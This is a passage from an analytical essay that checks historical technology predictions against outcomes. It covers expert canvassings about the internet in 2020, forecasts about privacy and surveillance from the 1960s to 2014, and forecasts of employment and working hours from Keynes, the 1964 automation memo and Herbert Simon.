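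Neither scenario about virtual reality came close to being true. Manufacturers shipped fewer than ten million headsets in 2024, compared with more than a billion smartphones. Some people developed serious problems with online games, and a scorer who counted those games as virtual reality could call the first scenario partly right. But most people in advanced communities were not working more productively in virtual worlds than outside them. Susan Mernit, a former executive at Yahoo and America Online, had doubted that such worlds would enter the mainstream so quickly.

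Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020), the online edition of the review, calls the prediction about work and private time "indisputably true" because COVID-19 sent so many people home to work. That is too generous, because people who work at home can still keep fixed hours, and those who worked there during a lockdown had not chosen to. Phones and email had blurred the line between work and private time by 2020, but the scenario also said that workers had removed it "willingly" and were better off. France gave employees a legal right to disconnect from work in 2017, and Australia did so in 2024, which suggests that many workers did not welcome the change.

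The mobile access scenario was right about coverage. Networks fast enough for internet use reached about 93 percent of the world's population by 2020 and about 96 percent by 2025. But in 2019 only 53.6 percent of people used the internet. A gigabyte of mobile data cost an average of $0.88 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $75.20 in Zimbabwe. Many of the 43 percent who disagreed with the scenario had expected something like this. They thought engineers could build the network, but that companies protecting their profits and governments protecting their control would get in the way.

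The two remaining scenarios cannot be judged because each can reasonably be read as right or wrong. People are smarter in the sense that they can use a search engine to answer questions that once would have taken a trip to a library. Without that help, they do not seem to have improved much. A survey of adult skills published in December 2024 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that literacy had clearly improved over the previous decade in only two of them, Finland and Denmark. The internet may have had little to do with these results.

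"Responsive" institutions raise the same difficulty. In another OECD survey published in 2024, about two-thirds of recent users were satisfied with administrative services, but only about two in five people thought that a poor public service would improve if many people complained. These figures suggest that institutions work reasonably well but don't respond to complaints. The scenario also grouped governments, businesses and charities together. Mindy McAdams, a journalism professor, objected at the time that businesses had to respond to customers to survive and governments did not. Pew Research Center's *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future* reports that almost all respondents hedged in their written answers. One thought the direction was right but ten years was too short.

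### Adoption against effects

Three of the nine scenarios, those about mobile access and virtual reality, are mainly forecasts of adoption. All three can be judged, compared with four of the six about effects. None of the nine came true in full.

The effect forecasts look better when judged by the answer most respondents chose. The majority was right about two of the four effects that can be judged, tolerance and English, but not fully right about any of the three adoption forecasts. Both successes came from rejecting a scenario, so they may not contradict the usual view that effects are harder to predict. A scenario can be improbable even when every part is likely, because the probabilities of its parts multiply.

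Respondents rejected two scenarios and were right both times. Of the seven they accepted, two were partly right, three were wrong and two cannot be judged. Pew described the respondents to the question about institutions as a "largely pro-technology group", and enthusiasm probably explains some of this difference. But the organisers often combined several claims in one scenario, which would have produced a similar pattern even among neutral experts.

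### What the respondents say they missed

Vogels and colleagues interviewed nine of the original respondents in late 2020. One of them, the futurist Jamais Cascio, had argued against Carr in 2009. Cascio said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He and other futurists had seen the internet as a technology of the mind but treated the mind as if it were only intelligence.

Cascio's explanation is that the popular services of the 2000s, such as blogs, mostly made information easier to find. He now thinks the internet matters more as a way for people to interact, and that constant messages designed to provoke a reaction harm thinking more than hours of following links on Wikipedia. He also admitted that, like many forecasters, he had assumed that helping groups on the margins of society find one another was good in itself, and had forgotten that some are on the margins because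 they are harmful.

In 2007–08, Christine Boese, a digital strategist, correctly expected the internet to increase polarisation. But she thought polarisation depended on people being separated by screens, and was surprised when it spread to face-to-face life. Personalised feeds were not yet a powerful social force when she made the prediction.

At least one respondent, Larry Press of California State University, wrote in his 2009–10 answer that he expected changes in emotion and personality to be more marked than changes in intelligence. His vote could not record this, because both statements in the pair were about intelligence. The organisers did use another pair, recorded in ICTlogy's *PEW*, to ask whether the internet would prove mostly bad for respondents' own friendships, marriages and other relationships. That question would not have picked up anger between strangers.

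Cascio's new view is also a claim about an effect, so it needs evidence as much as the old one did. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some American users to leave Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and compared them with users who left for only one week. The group that stayed away longer reported feeling better by about 0.06 standard deviations, a small difference, according to results published in 2025. The experiment could not show what Facebook does to a whole society, because the people who left still lived among people who used it. But it suggests that the direct effect on a typical user's mood is smaller than Cascio's account implies.

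### Whether the review chose flattering examples

The four canvassings contained 33 questions about 2020, not counting one about spending priorities, so the organisers could have chosen to review the topics on which their experts did best. This is easy to check for the first two canvassings, because *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) and *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (Elon University, 2008) give the wording and results of all 15 scenarios. The review left out nine of them.

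The majority was right about two of the nine. In 2007–08, 78 percent of experts expected engineers to improve the internet's original design rather than replace it, and 60 percent disagreed that copyright enforcement would become strict and automatic.

They were partly right about three more predictions. Mobile phones became the main way of going online, as 77 percent expected, but they were not the only connection for most of the world's people. Touch and voice controls became common, as 64 percent expected, but typing in the air on projected keyboards did not. In 2005–06, 58 percent thought some people would withdraw from modern society and others would commit violence in protest against technology. Arsonists attacked dozens of British phone masts in 2020, but no distinct culture of people who refuse technology had formed around such acts.

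The worst miss was a scenario in which city-states, corporate groupings and other networks would replace national boundaries by 2020. Respondents agreed with it by 52 to 44 percent. Two other scenarios, about openness and privacy, produced no majority. In the last scenario, autonomous technology would create dangers that nobody would recognise until it was too late to reverse them. That prediction is almost impossible to check.

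Six of the nine scenarios that the review omitted can be scored. The majority of experts was right about two of them, partly right about three and wrong about one. On the six scenarios that the review took from the same canvassings, the majority was right about two, partly right about two and wrong about two. The review's choice of topics therefore did not make the experts look more accurate than they were.

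Including the 15 omitted questions from the later canvassings might change this, but some would be hard to score. In 2009–10, 80 percent agreed that the popular gadgets of 2020 would often come "out of the blue", but whether a gadget did so depends on whom you ask. Pew Internet's *The Future of Higher Education* reports that 60 percent of the 2011 respondents expected universities to adopt distance learning on a mass scale by 2020. Universities did so almost overnight that year because of the pandemic, which was unrelated to the respondents' arguments.

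The review's choice of people is more open to criticism. Hundreds of people wrote answers in each canvassing, so a few were bound to look perceptive later. The authors also judged some interviewees generously. They credit Louis Nauges, a French technology executive, with anticipating the effects of mobile connections well. Nauges was right in 2006 that mobile internet would dominate, but he also predicted that by 2020 most mobile networks would provide at least one gigabit per second "anywhere, anytime", which was about 20 times the actual average speed that year.

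Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, predicted that by 2020 society would be well into replacing its industrial-age institutions. In 2020 he said the change had been surprisingly slow and would need another ten years to become clear. He has been presented as someone who saw the change coming, but by his own account he was wrong about the date.

### Predictions from 1990 to 1995

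Before the canvassings began, staff and students at Elon had collected more than 4,200 predictions about the internet, made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. They modelled the project on Pool's study of the telephone. Scoring the whole collection for accuracy would be valuable because it includes people who were not answering someone else's questions.

Elon University compared the early statements with a 2004 survey of experts about the following ten years. It described the "general drift" of opinion on each subject but did not count how many predictions came true. Most of the early commentary predicted that people would be able to copy digital products freely, that governments and businesses would use networked devices for surveillance, and that the internet would increase civic involvement. The first two had plainly happened by 2014. The third is much less clear, since online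 groups multiplied while many older clubs and churches lost members.

Many of the early predictions also lack a date, and some of the dated ones are not due yet. In 1994 Kevin Kelly of Wired wrote that copyright law as people knew it would be dead in 50 years, so nobody can score it until 2044.

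## Predicting the loss or protection of privacy

Whether surveillance through networked devices amounts to the end of privacy depends on what the word covers. A prediction that privacy will end can contain five claims, which may come true at different times or not at all:

- Means: machines can collect, store and link information about people.
- Amount: governments and companies collect more of it.
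- Law: legislators and courts permit or restrict what the collectors do.
- Norms and behaviour: people expect less privacy, or act as if they do.
- Harm: people lose something as a result, such as money, a job or control over what others know.

A claim about the means of collecting data is a capability forecast. A claim about how much data is collected is close to an adoption forecast, with the collectors as the adopters. The other three kinds of claim are effect forecasts. A country can pass a strict privacy law while companies collect more data, and people can worry more about their privacy while giving up more of it.

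Harm also varies from person to person. In *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (2003), the American legal scholar Alan Westin pointed out that people in need must reveal sensitive information to get government support, while the affluent do not have to. Yet the press and political rivals intrude most on the rich and famous. A forecast about people's privacy in general can therefore be right for one group and wrong for the other.

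### The data centre that nobody built

In April 1965 a committee of economists recommended that the US government build a national data centre for research. Kraus recounts in *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (2013) that twenty federal agencies then held over 600 major data sets on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers often could not use the data or even find out they existed. The centre would gather the tapes, make them compatible and give researchers totals instead of individual records. Edgar Dunn, the consultant who reviewed the plan for the government, thought the greatest need was to link records from different files.

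A House of Representatives subcommittee held hearings in July 1966 under Cornelius Gallagher, who said that the computer "neither forgives nor forgets", according to The MIT Press Reader's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* Gallagher accepted that the planners of the statistical centre did not intend to build files on individuals, but he worried about what an innocent centre "could turn into as the years roll by". The writer Vance Packard told the subcommittee that Big Brother, if he ever came to the United States, might be a bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency. A North Carolina newspaper predicted that the computer would "ultimately" hold every citizen's school grades, personality traits and police record.

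These warnings are about amount and harm, and none of them gives a year. Arthur Miller, a law professor who wrote *The Assault on Privacy* (1971), also gave no date when he wrote in 1967 that a central computer "might become the heart of a government surveillance system". He repeated the fear in a 1971 lecture, which appears in *Privacy, a Public Concern*, a handbook from the White House's Domestic Council Committee on the Right of Privacy and the Council of State Governments. Miller also thought, again without setting a date, that a doctor might one day use a patient's identification number to call up medical records from a central data bank. Several countries now have such systems.

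Much of the lecture described what was already happening. Army intelligence units had been keeping files on lawful political groups, including the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. A 1966 Senate survey had found that the federal government held more than three billion records on individuals, or about 15 for every American.

Supporters of the centre replied that statistics would not identify anyone. Paul Armer, a computer specialist at RAND, gave the Senate a reason to doubt this in *Privacy Aspects of the Cashless and Checkless Society* (1968). He had once surveyed salaries in his field and arranged for an accounting firm to pass him the answers on cards without names. The cards held little besides each person's salary, degree and region. When he sorted them by salary and picked up the top ten, he knew at once who all ten people were. It was therefore already possible to identify at least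 some people in anonymous data before anyone had built the centre.

### Two dates, 1975 and 2000

In 1968, a year after his book *Privacy and Freedom*, Westin set out his fears for 1975 in a Playboy article describing an ordinary citizen's day. Gizmodo's *In Dystopian 1975, The Government’s “Snooping Machine” Watches Us All* summarises the article. A camera at a motorway tollgate reads the man's licence plate and checks it against a list of wanted people. He pays with a thumbprint, his voice and a national identity number, because cash is used only as pocket change. The authorities keep four master files on every American, covering education, employment, finances and dealings with the government.

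These predictions about means, amount and behaviour were all wrong. They had a seven-year horizon and would have counted as late if they had come true by 1977, but none did. British police scientists began developing automatic plate readers in about 1976, but police forces did not use them widely until decades later. In 1977 Americans still paid for most things with cash and cheques, and no agency kept four master files on everyone.

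Storage was the most realistic part of the story. Westin wrote that a new laser system could store roughly twenty typed pages about each American on one reel of tape. That is about six trillion characters, which now fit on one ordinary hard drive. If he meant the story as a warning of what could happen, its failure to come true by 1975 does not count as a failed prediction.

Armer told the Senate that experts expected a society without cash or cheques sometime between 1975 and 2000. He suspected that each of them defined it differently, and noted that most people who spoke of such a society meant only that cash and cheques would become much less important. The forecast cannot be judged without knowing which meaning the experts intended. Americans still wrote more than 40 billion cheques in 2000, which makes the literal forecast wrong, but credit and debit cards had taken a large enough share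 of payments by then to make the looser one right.

Armer also divided the question of amount into four parts: the share of payments a system records, the detail it keeps about each one, how far the records are gathered in one place, and how quickly they get there. Card payments have since moved a long way towards his extreme case in speed and in the share recorded. But the records are spread among many banks, card networks and shops instead of held in one central computer, and a card network's records often show the shop and the total but not what the customer bought.

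### What Westin found when he went to look

Westin then set out to check whether his warning was coming true. With the sociologist Michael Baker and a small team, he spent three years studying how American organisations used computers to keep records about people. The team visited 55 of the organisations that made the most advanced use of computers, and more than 1,500 others answered a postal survey. *Databanks in a Free Society*, published in 1972, reports the results and describes 14 organisations in detail, including the Social Security Administration, the FBI's crime information centre, Bank of America and the Mormon church.

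Critics had feared that computers would lead organisations to collect more intrusive information, merge separate files and share confidential records with new recipients. Westin reported, in a summary reprinted in *Privacy, a Public Concern*, that this was not yet happening in the great majority of the organisations his team visited. Most had carried over their rules for paper records, and computerisation had neither expanded nor reduced people's rights to inspect and challenge their files. Even the most advanced organisations kept their most sensitive information on paper.

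Computers had made records more complete and up to date, sped up answers to inquiries, and widened existing exchanges of data among police forces and credit agencies. Westin blamed the public's misunderstanding partly on managers, who had boasted about what their systems could do. He also thought exaggerated fears were dangerous, because people might stop fighting for privacy if they wrongly believed they had already lost.

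The finding is more credible because it went against Westin's earlier warnings and because Miller and Gallagher both sat on the project's advisory group. But the team could see only what organisations chose to show them, and the 14 detailed profiles do not include the Army, whose files on protesters were among the worst abuses known at the time. The study is good evidence about means and amount in ordinary record-keeping, but weaker evidence about harm.

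The book itself expected computers to improve during the rest of the 1970s without changing the nature of the problem, and data-sharing between organisations to become easier and cheaper. Both forecasts came true when expected. It also predicted, without giving a date, that one or two large systems would dominate in each of several areas. This happened with charge cards and airline reservations but not with bank accounts.

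Westin and Baker called 1973 to 1978 a critical period for setting rules. Nobody can score the word "critical", but countries did set rules in those years. Sweden passed a national data protection law in 1973, West Germany in 1977 and France in 1978.

### Whether the warnings prevented the harm

President Gerald Ford signed the US Privacy Act on 31 December 1974. It gave people the right to see and correct records that federal agencies held about them, and limited how agencies could share those records. The warnings of the 1960s were self-altering predictions if they led to the Act and the Act prevented what they described.

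The evidence that a prediction changed the outcome is strongest for the data centre itself. Armer testified in February 1968 that the hearings of the previous two years had greatly affected its political feasibility. That August, Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until ways to protect privacy had been fully explored, and the government never built it. A prediction that the centre would become a surveillance system cannot be judged, because the reaction to that prediction stopped the centre from being built.

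The link to the Privacy Act is looser. Kraus treats the Act as the culmination of fears about the data centre. A publisher's description on the TeachPrivacy blog credits Westin's two books with prompting American privacy legislation, but that description is marketing. The *Transmittal Letter to Secretary*, from the government advisory committee whose 1973 report shaped the Act, is better evidence. In it, the committee named *Databanks in a Free Society* among the reports whose concerns it shared. But the Watergate scandal, in which President Richard Nixon's aides spied on his opponents, had given Congress another reason to distrust government files.

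The Act's timing is a reason not to give it too much credit for preventing the changes people feared. Westin and Baker found in 1972, two years before Congress passed it, that those changes had not happened, and they attributed this to technical and organisational obstacles. The warnings up to that point had mostly been too early.

The 1974 Act applied mainly to federal agencies. If it was all that prevented detailed files on every American, such files should have appeared where it did not apply. They did, though much later. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission reported that one data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, had 3,000 categories of data on nearly every American consumer. This comparison is only suggestive, because companies had commercial reasons to build such files and, by then, far better computers.

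The Act also did not stop agencies from linking their own files. In 1977 federal officials began comparing welfare rolls with government payrolls to find fraud, which they did without a central data centre. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. Gallagher's warning could still come true, because it gave no date.

The warnings therefore changed the law and stopped one project, but did not stop the growth in data collection. The MIT Press Reader argues that the hearings concentrated on the state and paid too little attention to other dangers. That criticism seems fair of the hearings but less so of the scholars, who also discussed private companies. Miller described in his lecture how Reader's Digest had used a computer to make a mailing list of its subscribers' neighbours, and Armer pointed out that market forces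 would do little to protect people from credit bureaus.

### The 2014 question, part by part

Pew Research Center's *The Future of Privacy* (2014) canvassed 2,511 respondents on whether policy makers and technology innovators would create a "secure, popularly accepted, and trusted privacy-rights infrastructure by 2025". The infrastructure also had to allow for business innovation and profit, and offer people easy ways to protect their information. Of the respondents, 55 percent said no and 45 percent said yes.

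The question did not include a location for the infrastructure, though about 84 percent of respondents were in North America. Anything that comes true by 2028 will count as right but late.

Europe has the legal foundation for such an infrastructure. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since May 2018, and regulators had imposed nearly €6 billion in fines under it by early 2025. The law was fairly easy to predict, because the European Commission had proposed it in 2012. The US Congress considered general privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither. About twenty states had passed their own by the end of 2025, and three of those laws took effect in January 2026. People who answered yes were therefore right about the law in Europe but have so far been wrong about it in the United States as a whole.

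The prediction about security was partly right, because information is now better protected as it travels between people but not once companies store it. Browsers now load most web pages over encrypted connections, compared with about 30 percent in early 2014. WhatsApp, which now has about three billion users, gave all its users end-to-end encryption in 2016, so the company cannot read their messages. Encryption of this kind does much less to protect the data that companies store. In 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, and exposed the data of about 190 million people.

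Public acceptance and trust did not develop, at least in the United States. In a 2023 Pew survey, 81 percent of American adults said they were concerned about how companies used their data, and 73 percent felt they had little or no control over it. In a 2024 EU survey, 72 percent of Europeans said they had heard of the data protection regulation, but this does not show that they trust the companies it covers.

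Business did well. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, earns nearly all its money from advertising, and its yearly revenue grew from about $12 billion in 2014 to about $165 billion in 2024. The prediction about business came true on time, but this was also the easiest part of the question to predict.

The prediction seems partly right, because easy choices exist for a few purposes. Since 2021 iPhone owners have been able to refuse tracking across other companies' apps by answering one question. In January 2026 California opened a website where residents can ask every registered data broker to delete their information. Elsewhere people still face long policies and repeated requests for consent. In November 2025 the European Commission itself proposed reducing the number of cookie banners, the notices that ask permission to track visitors to a website.

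### Whether 55 percent shows foresight

The infrastructure as a whole did not exist in 2025, so the majority was right. It will still be right in 2028 unless a great deal changes by then.

That is weak evidence of the majority's skill, because the question made "no" the safer answer. If each of the five conditions independently had a 0.8 chance of coming true, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The conditions were not independent, since a secure system would be easier to trust, but even someone fairly optimistic about each one should probably have voted no.

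A 55 to 45 split is also close to even. A forecaster who took it as a 45 percent chance of success would have a Brier score of 0.20 (0.45²), only slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent.

The two camps disagreed less than their votes imply. Jim Hendler, a computer scientist who helped develop the web, explained that he voted yes because it was the only way to indicate that he expected significant progress, although he thought many problems would remain. Others who voted yes expected people to get used to living in public and stop objecting, so they were predicting resignation more than protection. Many who voted no also thought living in public was the new normal. David Clark, whose 2006 answer about English had held up well, gave a better forecast in his written answer than a yes or no could express. He expected a fragmentary form of the infrastructure, with Europe working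 from the top down and the United States from the bottom up.

### What the written answers predicted

Most of the dated claims are in those written answers. The table lists 14 of these claims, chosen to cover all five kinds and to be reasonably definite. Pew Research Center printed only a selection of the answers, so the table cannot show how often the respondents as a group were right.

| Kind | Respondent | Prediction for 2025, unless stated | Verdict |
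|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Doc Searls, Harvard | New tools let people deal with companies in full privacy, within three to five years | Wrong |
| Means | Vint Cerf, Google | Companies come under pressure to adopt two-factor login and end-to-end encryption | Right on time |
| Means | Henning Schulzrinne, Columbia University | Privacy tools are costly or awkward, and only the most sophisticated 1% use them | Wrong so far |
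| Amount | Bill Woodcock, Packet Clearing House | Companies collect even more personal data than in 2014 | Right on time |
| Amount | Hal Varian, Google | Continuous monitoring is the norm | Right on time |
| Law | Anonymous promoter of the internet | National privacy laws are harmonised worldwide | Wrong so far |
| Law | Henning Schulzrinne | Countries make very different choices, and the US stays in stalemate | Right on time |
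| Law | John Savage, Brown University | Democracies agree on rules for commercial data but keep spying for national security | Right on time |
| Norms | Jonathan Grudin, Microsoft | Concern about privacy decreases | Wrong so far |
| Norms | Stewart Baker, lawyer | The practices that shocked people in 2014 no longer bother them much | Wrong so far |
| Norms | Hal Varian | The privacy debate of 2014 seems quaint | Wrong so far |
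| Norms | Joe Kochan, US Ignite | People want more privacy but give up more control of their data | Right on time |
| Harm | Hal Varian | Norms and regulation mean that less privacy does less harm | Cannot be judged |
| Harm | danah boyd, Microsoft | People know far more about the misuse of data but have as little power over it | Partly right |

Among the legal forecasts, the anonymous prediction of global harmonisation failed most clearly. More than 140 countries now have data protection laws, many of which borrow from Europe's, but China's 2021 law and India's 2023 law give the state much wider exemptions. Savage correctly expected less harmonisation. The EU and the United States reached a new agreement on commercial data in 2023, after European judges had struck down two earlier ones. In 2024 Congress renewed the law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual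 warrants. Schulzrinne's prediction of stalemate was accurate for Congress but not for the states.

Pessimists made mistakes too. Schulzrinne and Kate Crawford, a researcher who expected privacy to become a luxury, did not foresee that companies would give billions of people free encrypted messaging.

Judith Donath, a fellow at Harvard, expected people to use face recognition to identify strangers in the street, and to find anyone without an online profile a little creepy. In 2024 two students built a tool for identifying strangers with camera glasses and a public search engine, but most people still don't look up the strangers they sit near on the train.

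Predictions about harm are almost impossible to score. Americans reported about 1.1 million identity thefts to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, compared with about 330,000 in 2014, which counts against Varian's prediction. But the number of reports depends on how easy it is to file one, and nobody counts the jobs lost or opinions left unspoken because of surveillance. Boyd was right that most Americans feel powerless over their data, but Europeans and Californians have gained legal rights to obtain their data and have it deleted.

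Both predictions about how much data would be collected came true on time, as did two of the three about law but only one of the four about norms. The predictions about collection were also the safest, since companies and governments already had strong reasons to collect more in 2014. The share of Americans who told Pew they were concerned about how the government used their data rose from 64 to 71 percent between 2019 and 2023, although Grudin had reasonably argued that young people would not miss a degree of privacy they had never known, and that they would make up more of the population by 2025.

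Baker and Varian made a similar mistake by assuming that people who accept tracking in return for a service do not mind it. Tom Standage, then digital editor of The Economist, by contrast saw the success of Snapchat, whose messages disappear, as a sign that young people did care about privacy. He expected companies to overreach repeatedly until customers and regulators restrained them. In 2018 it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and a year later the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion.

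## Predicting total employment and working hours

Governments count jobs far more carefully than losses of privacy, so anyone can look up how many people had work in the year a forecaster named. Working out how much machines affected that number is much harder.

### Why the total is hard to predict

The number of jobs in an economy depends on three other numbers:

jobs = output / (output per hour × hours per worker)

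Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week and make one unit an hour, or 4,000 units a week in all. A new machine then doubles output per hour. If total output and the 40-hour week stay the same, the economy needs only 50 workers. It still needs 100 if the week falls to 20 hours, or if the week stays at 40 hours and people buy 8,000 units. Someone who correctly predicts what the machine can do knows only the output per hour, and still has to guess total output and hours per worker.

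The loss of work to a machine is the easiest effect on employment to foresee. In a passage quoted in *Industrial Innovation Destroying Jobs*, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say discussed water carriers who lose work to machinery. He pointed out that cheaper water leaves customers with money to spend on other things, which creates demand and therefore work elsewhere. He also noted that people have to build the machines, and that machines come into use slowly enough to give workers time to adjust.

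Machines also create new tasks. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) gives the example of automatic telephone switches, which replaced operators but needed technicians, and later programmers, to maintain them. Few people in 1900 could have forecast those jobs.

Even a perfect count of jobs can't show how a machine affected employment, because that depends on how many jobs there would have been without it. If employment rises from 100 million to 105 million, the machine may have added 2 million jobs to what would have been 103 million, or removed 2 million from what would have been 107 million.

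Economists can sometimes estimate the missing figure by comparing places that adopted a machine to different degrees. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did this for industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007, and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues used a similar method in Germany and found that new service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost. This method works less well for a machine that every place adopts at once.

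### What would count as a hit

Literally testing a prediction that a technology "displaces more jobs than it creates" would require a count of the jobs the technology removed and created, which no statistical agency keeps. A more practical test is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have work, because it allows for population growth and leaves out most students and pensioners.

A forecast of large net job losses is right if that share falls clearly by the named date and stays down after any recession has passed, and wrong if the share holds steady or rises. A forecast of small net losses cannot be judged, because the effects of interest rates, trade and other factors would hide them. A rising share shows only that any losses from the technology were smaller than the gains from other causes, so the technology may still have removed more jobs than it created.

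The base rate favours predictions of little change. Annual average unemployment in the United States has stayed below 10 percent since 1941.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in 1930, as unemployment was rising on both sides of the Atlantic. He warned of "technological unemployment", which occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he thought it would be temporary. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be "between four and eight times as high" by 2030. He expected people to share the little work that remained, and suggested that "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" might keep them content.

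The forecast of living standards looks very likely to come true on time. American output per head in 2024 was about seven times its 1929 level. In *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, the economist Benjamin Friedman (2015) found that it was on course to reach eight times that level.

Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week is wrong so far. In Friedman's figures, the American full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and not quite 39 in 1970, so Keynes was extending a real trend. The decline then stopped, and the average was 38.5 hours in 2012. Germans, who have one of the shortest working years in the rich world, average about 26 hours a week when holidays are included. The forecast will count as right but late only if the fifteen-hour week arrives by 2040.

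Keynes assumed there would be no important wars or increase in population, but the Second World War followed and the world's population has quadrupled. These events are a weak excuse for his error about working hours, because he attached those assumptions to his forecast of economic growth, and the growth came anyway.

He also thought that people might soon run farms, mines and factories with a quarter of the usual effort. Those industries employed nearly half of American workers in 1930 and employ about a tenth now, while producing far more. But the people no longer needed there took jobs in offices, shops and hospitals instead of working less.

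Friedman blames inequality for ending the decline in working hours. The median American family's income grew 2.8 percent a year after inflation from 1947 to 1973 but only 0.3 percent a year over the next four decades, so average income overstates how rich most families became. He doubts that people kept working because jobs had become more pleasant, since workers had been leaving farms and dangerous factories long before hours stopped falling.

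The timing supports Friedman's explanation, but the behaviour of the rich does not fit it well. From about 1980, very long working weeks became more common among American men, especially the highly paid, who could best afford to work less.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

After the Second World War, people began to fear machines that could control other machines. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". A 1965 lecture, excerpted in Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, checked a 1949 forecast of "a decade or more of ruin and despair". US civilian employment rose from 59 million in 1949 to 63 million in 1955.

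In March 1964 a committee of writers, academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", their word for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) wrote that a permanent jobless class was already forming. It estimated that only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 had come from private industry's own efforts. One signatory gave a similar breakdown for 1957 to 1963 in Commentary's *Automation and the State*. Government jobs accounted for 46 percent of job growth, government purchases for 19 percent, non-profit institutions for 16 percent and part-time private jobs for 14 percent, which left about 5 percent for other private jobs.

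The Committee noted that many authorities expected cybernation to be especially effective in some service industries, and concluded that if they were right, "no significant job creation will take place in the private sector in coming years". The wording is vague, but on any reasonable reading, significant job creation did take place. Private employers had about 49 million people on their payrolls in 1964, 58 million in 1969, 64 million in 1974 and 78 million in 1984.

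The Committee also wrongly expected that unemployment among black Americans would not fall substantially. The official rate for non-white workers fell from 9.6 percent in 1964 to 6.4 percent in 1969, although it was still about twice the white rate.

Private employment kept growing in the 1970s, when defence spending was shrinking as a share of the economy. This weakens one possible defence of the Committee's prediction, that the Vietnam War created the jobs. The Committee had warned that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending, and nobody can know what employment would have been in the late 1960s without the war.

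The sociologist Daniel Bell explained the unemployment better in The New York Review of Books in 1965. He argued that the economy had grown too slowly to employ both a larger labour force and the workers freed by rising productivity. He cited a survey of 1,325,000 federal employees, whose agencies were among the heaviest users of computers. Over three years computers had displaced 1,628 of them, and at most 2 percent of those workers had lost their jobs. Faster growth did bring unemployment down, from 5.2 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969.

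Johnson and Congress set up a national commission to study the matter. One member, the head of IBM, dissociated himself from any recommendations about computers because his company made them, according to the commission's 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*. The commission concluded that technical progress had not undergone a sharp break, "nor is it likely to" in the next decade. It expected demand to keep pace with technology if the government managed the economy well.

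This forecast was correct at its target date, although it would look wrong judged by the unemployment rate alone, which had reached 8.5 percent by 1975. Oil prices had quadrupled, and a deep recession had followed. Productivity was growing more slowly than before, so a surge in automation can't have caused the unemployment.

In *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener revived Keynes's hope of leisure by describing an America in which people worked seven and a half hours a day, four days a week, for 39 weeks a year. After public holidays, that came to 147 days, or about 1,100 hours. They presented it as one possible society, but the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber soon repeated it as a prediction. His prediction was wrong, since American workers averaged about 1,800 hours in 2000. German workers, who worked fewer hours than Americans, still averaged more than 1,100.

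### Herbert Simon's machines and workers

Herbert Simon, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel prize in economics, is the period's most useful forecaster for comparing inventions with their effects. Bell recounted in The New York Review of Books that Simon called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative.

Simon and his colleague Allen Newell made four ten-year forecasts in a speech that appears in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020). In 1960, writing about the company of 1985, Simon expected that machines would be able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than twenty-five years". In his best-known version of the claim, he predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. The American Interest dates this version to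 1956, but it also appears in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, which puts the deadline at 1985.

| Kind | Simon's forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Wrong |
| Capability | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Wrong |
| Capability | A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Cannot be judged |
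| Adoption | Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs | 1967 | Wrong |
| Capability | Machines match the brain's problem-solving | 1970 | Wrong |
| Capability | Machines can perform any human function in an organisation | 1985 | Wrong |
| Capability | Scientists have an extensive, tested theory of thought and its interaction with emotion | 1985 | Cannot be judged |
| Effect | More people work in maintenance, design, management and personal services | 1985 | Right on time |
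| Effect | Full employment continues | 1985 | Partly right |
| Effect | Average income reaches $14,000 | 1986 | Wrong |

According to Langlois, Simon said in 1994 that all his forecasts had come true except the one about chess, which was off by "only a factor of 4". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In an interview with Creative Computing (1983), two years before his deadline for machines to master every human function, Simon said a medical program called Caduceus was worth consulting on difficult cases. The program was impressive but far from able to replace a doctor.

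He based his calm about jobs on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* best at it. If a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic and a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation, an hour of computer time saves a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation. A company should therefore use the computer for arithmetic and keep its stenographers, even though the computer is faster at dictation too.

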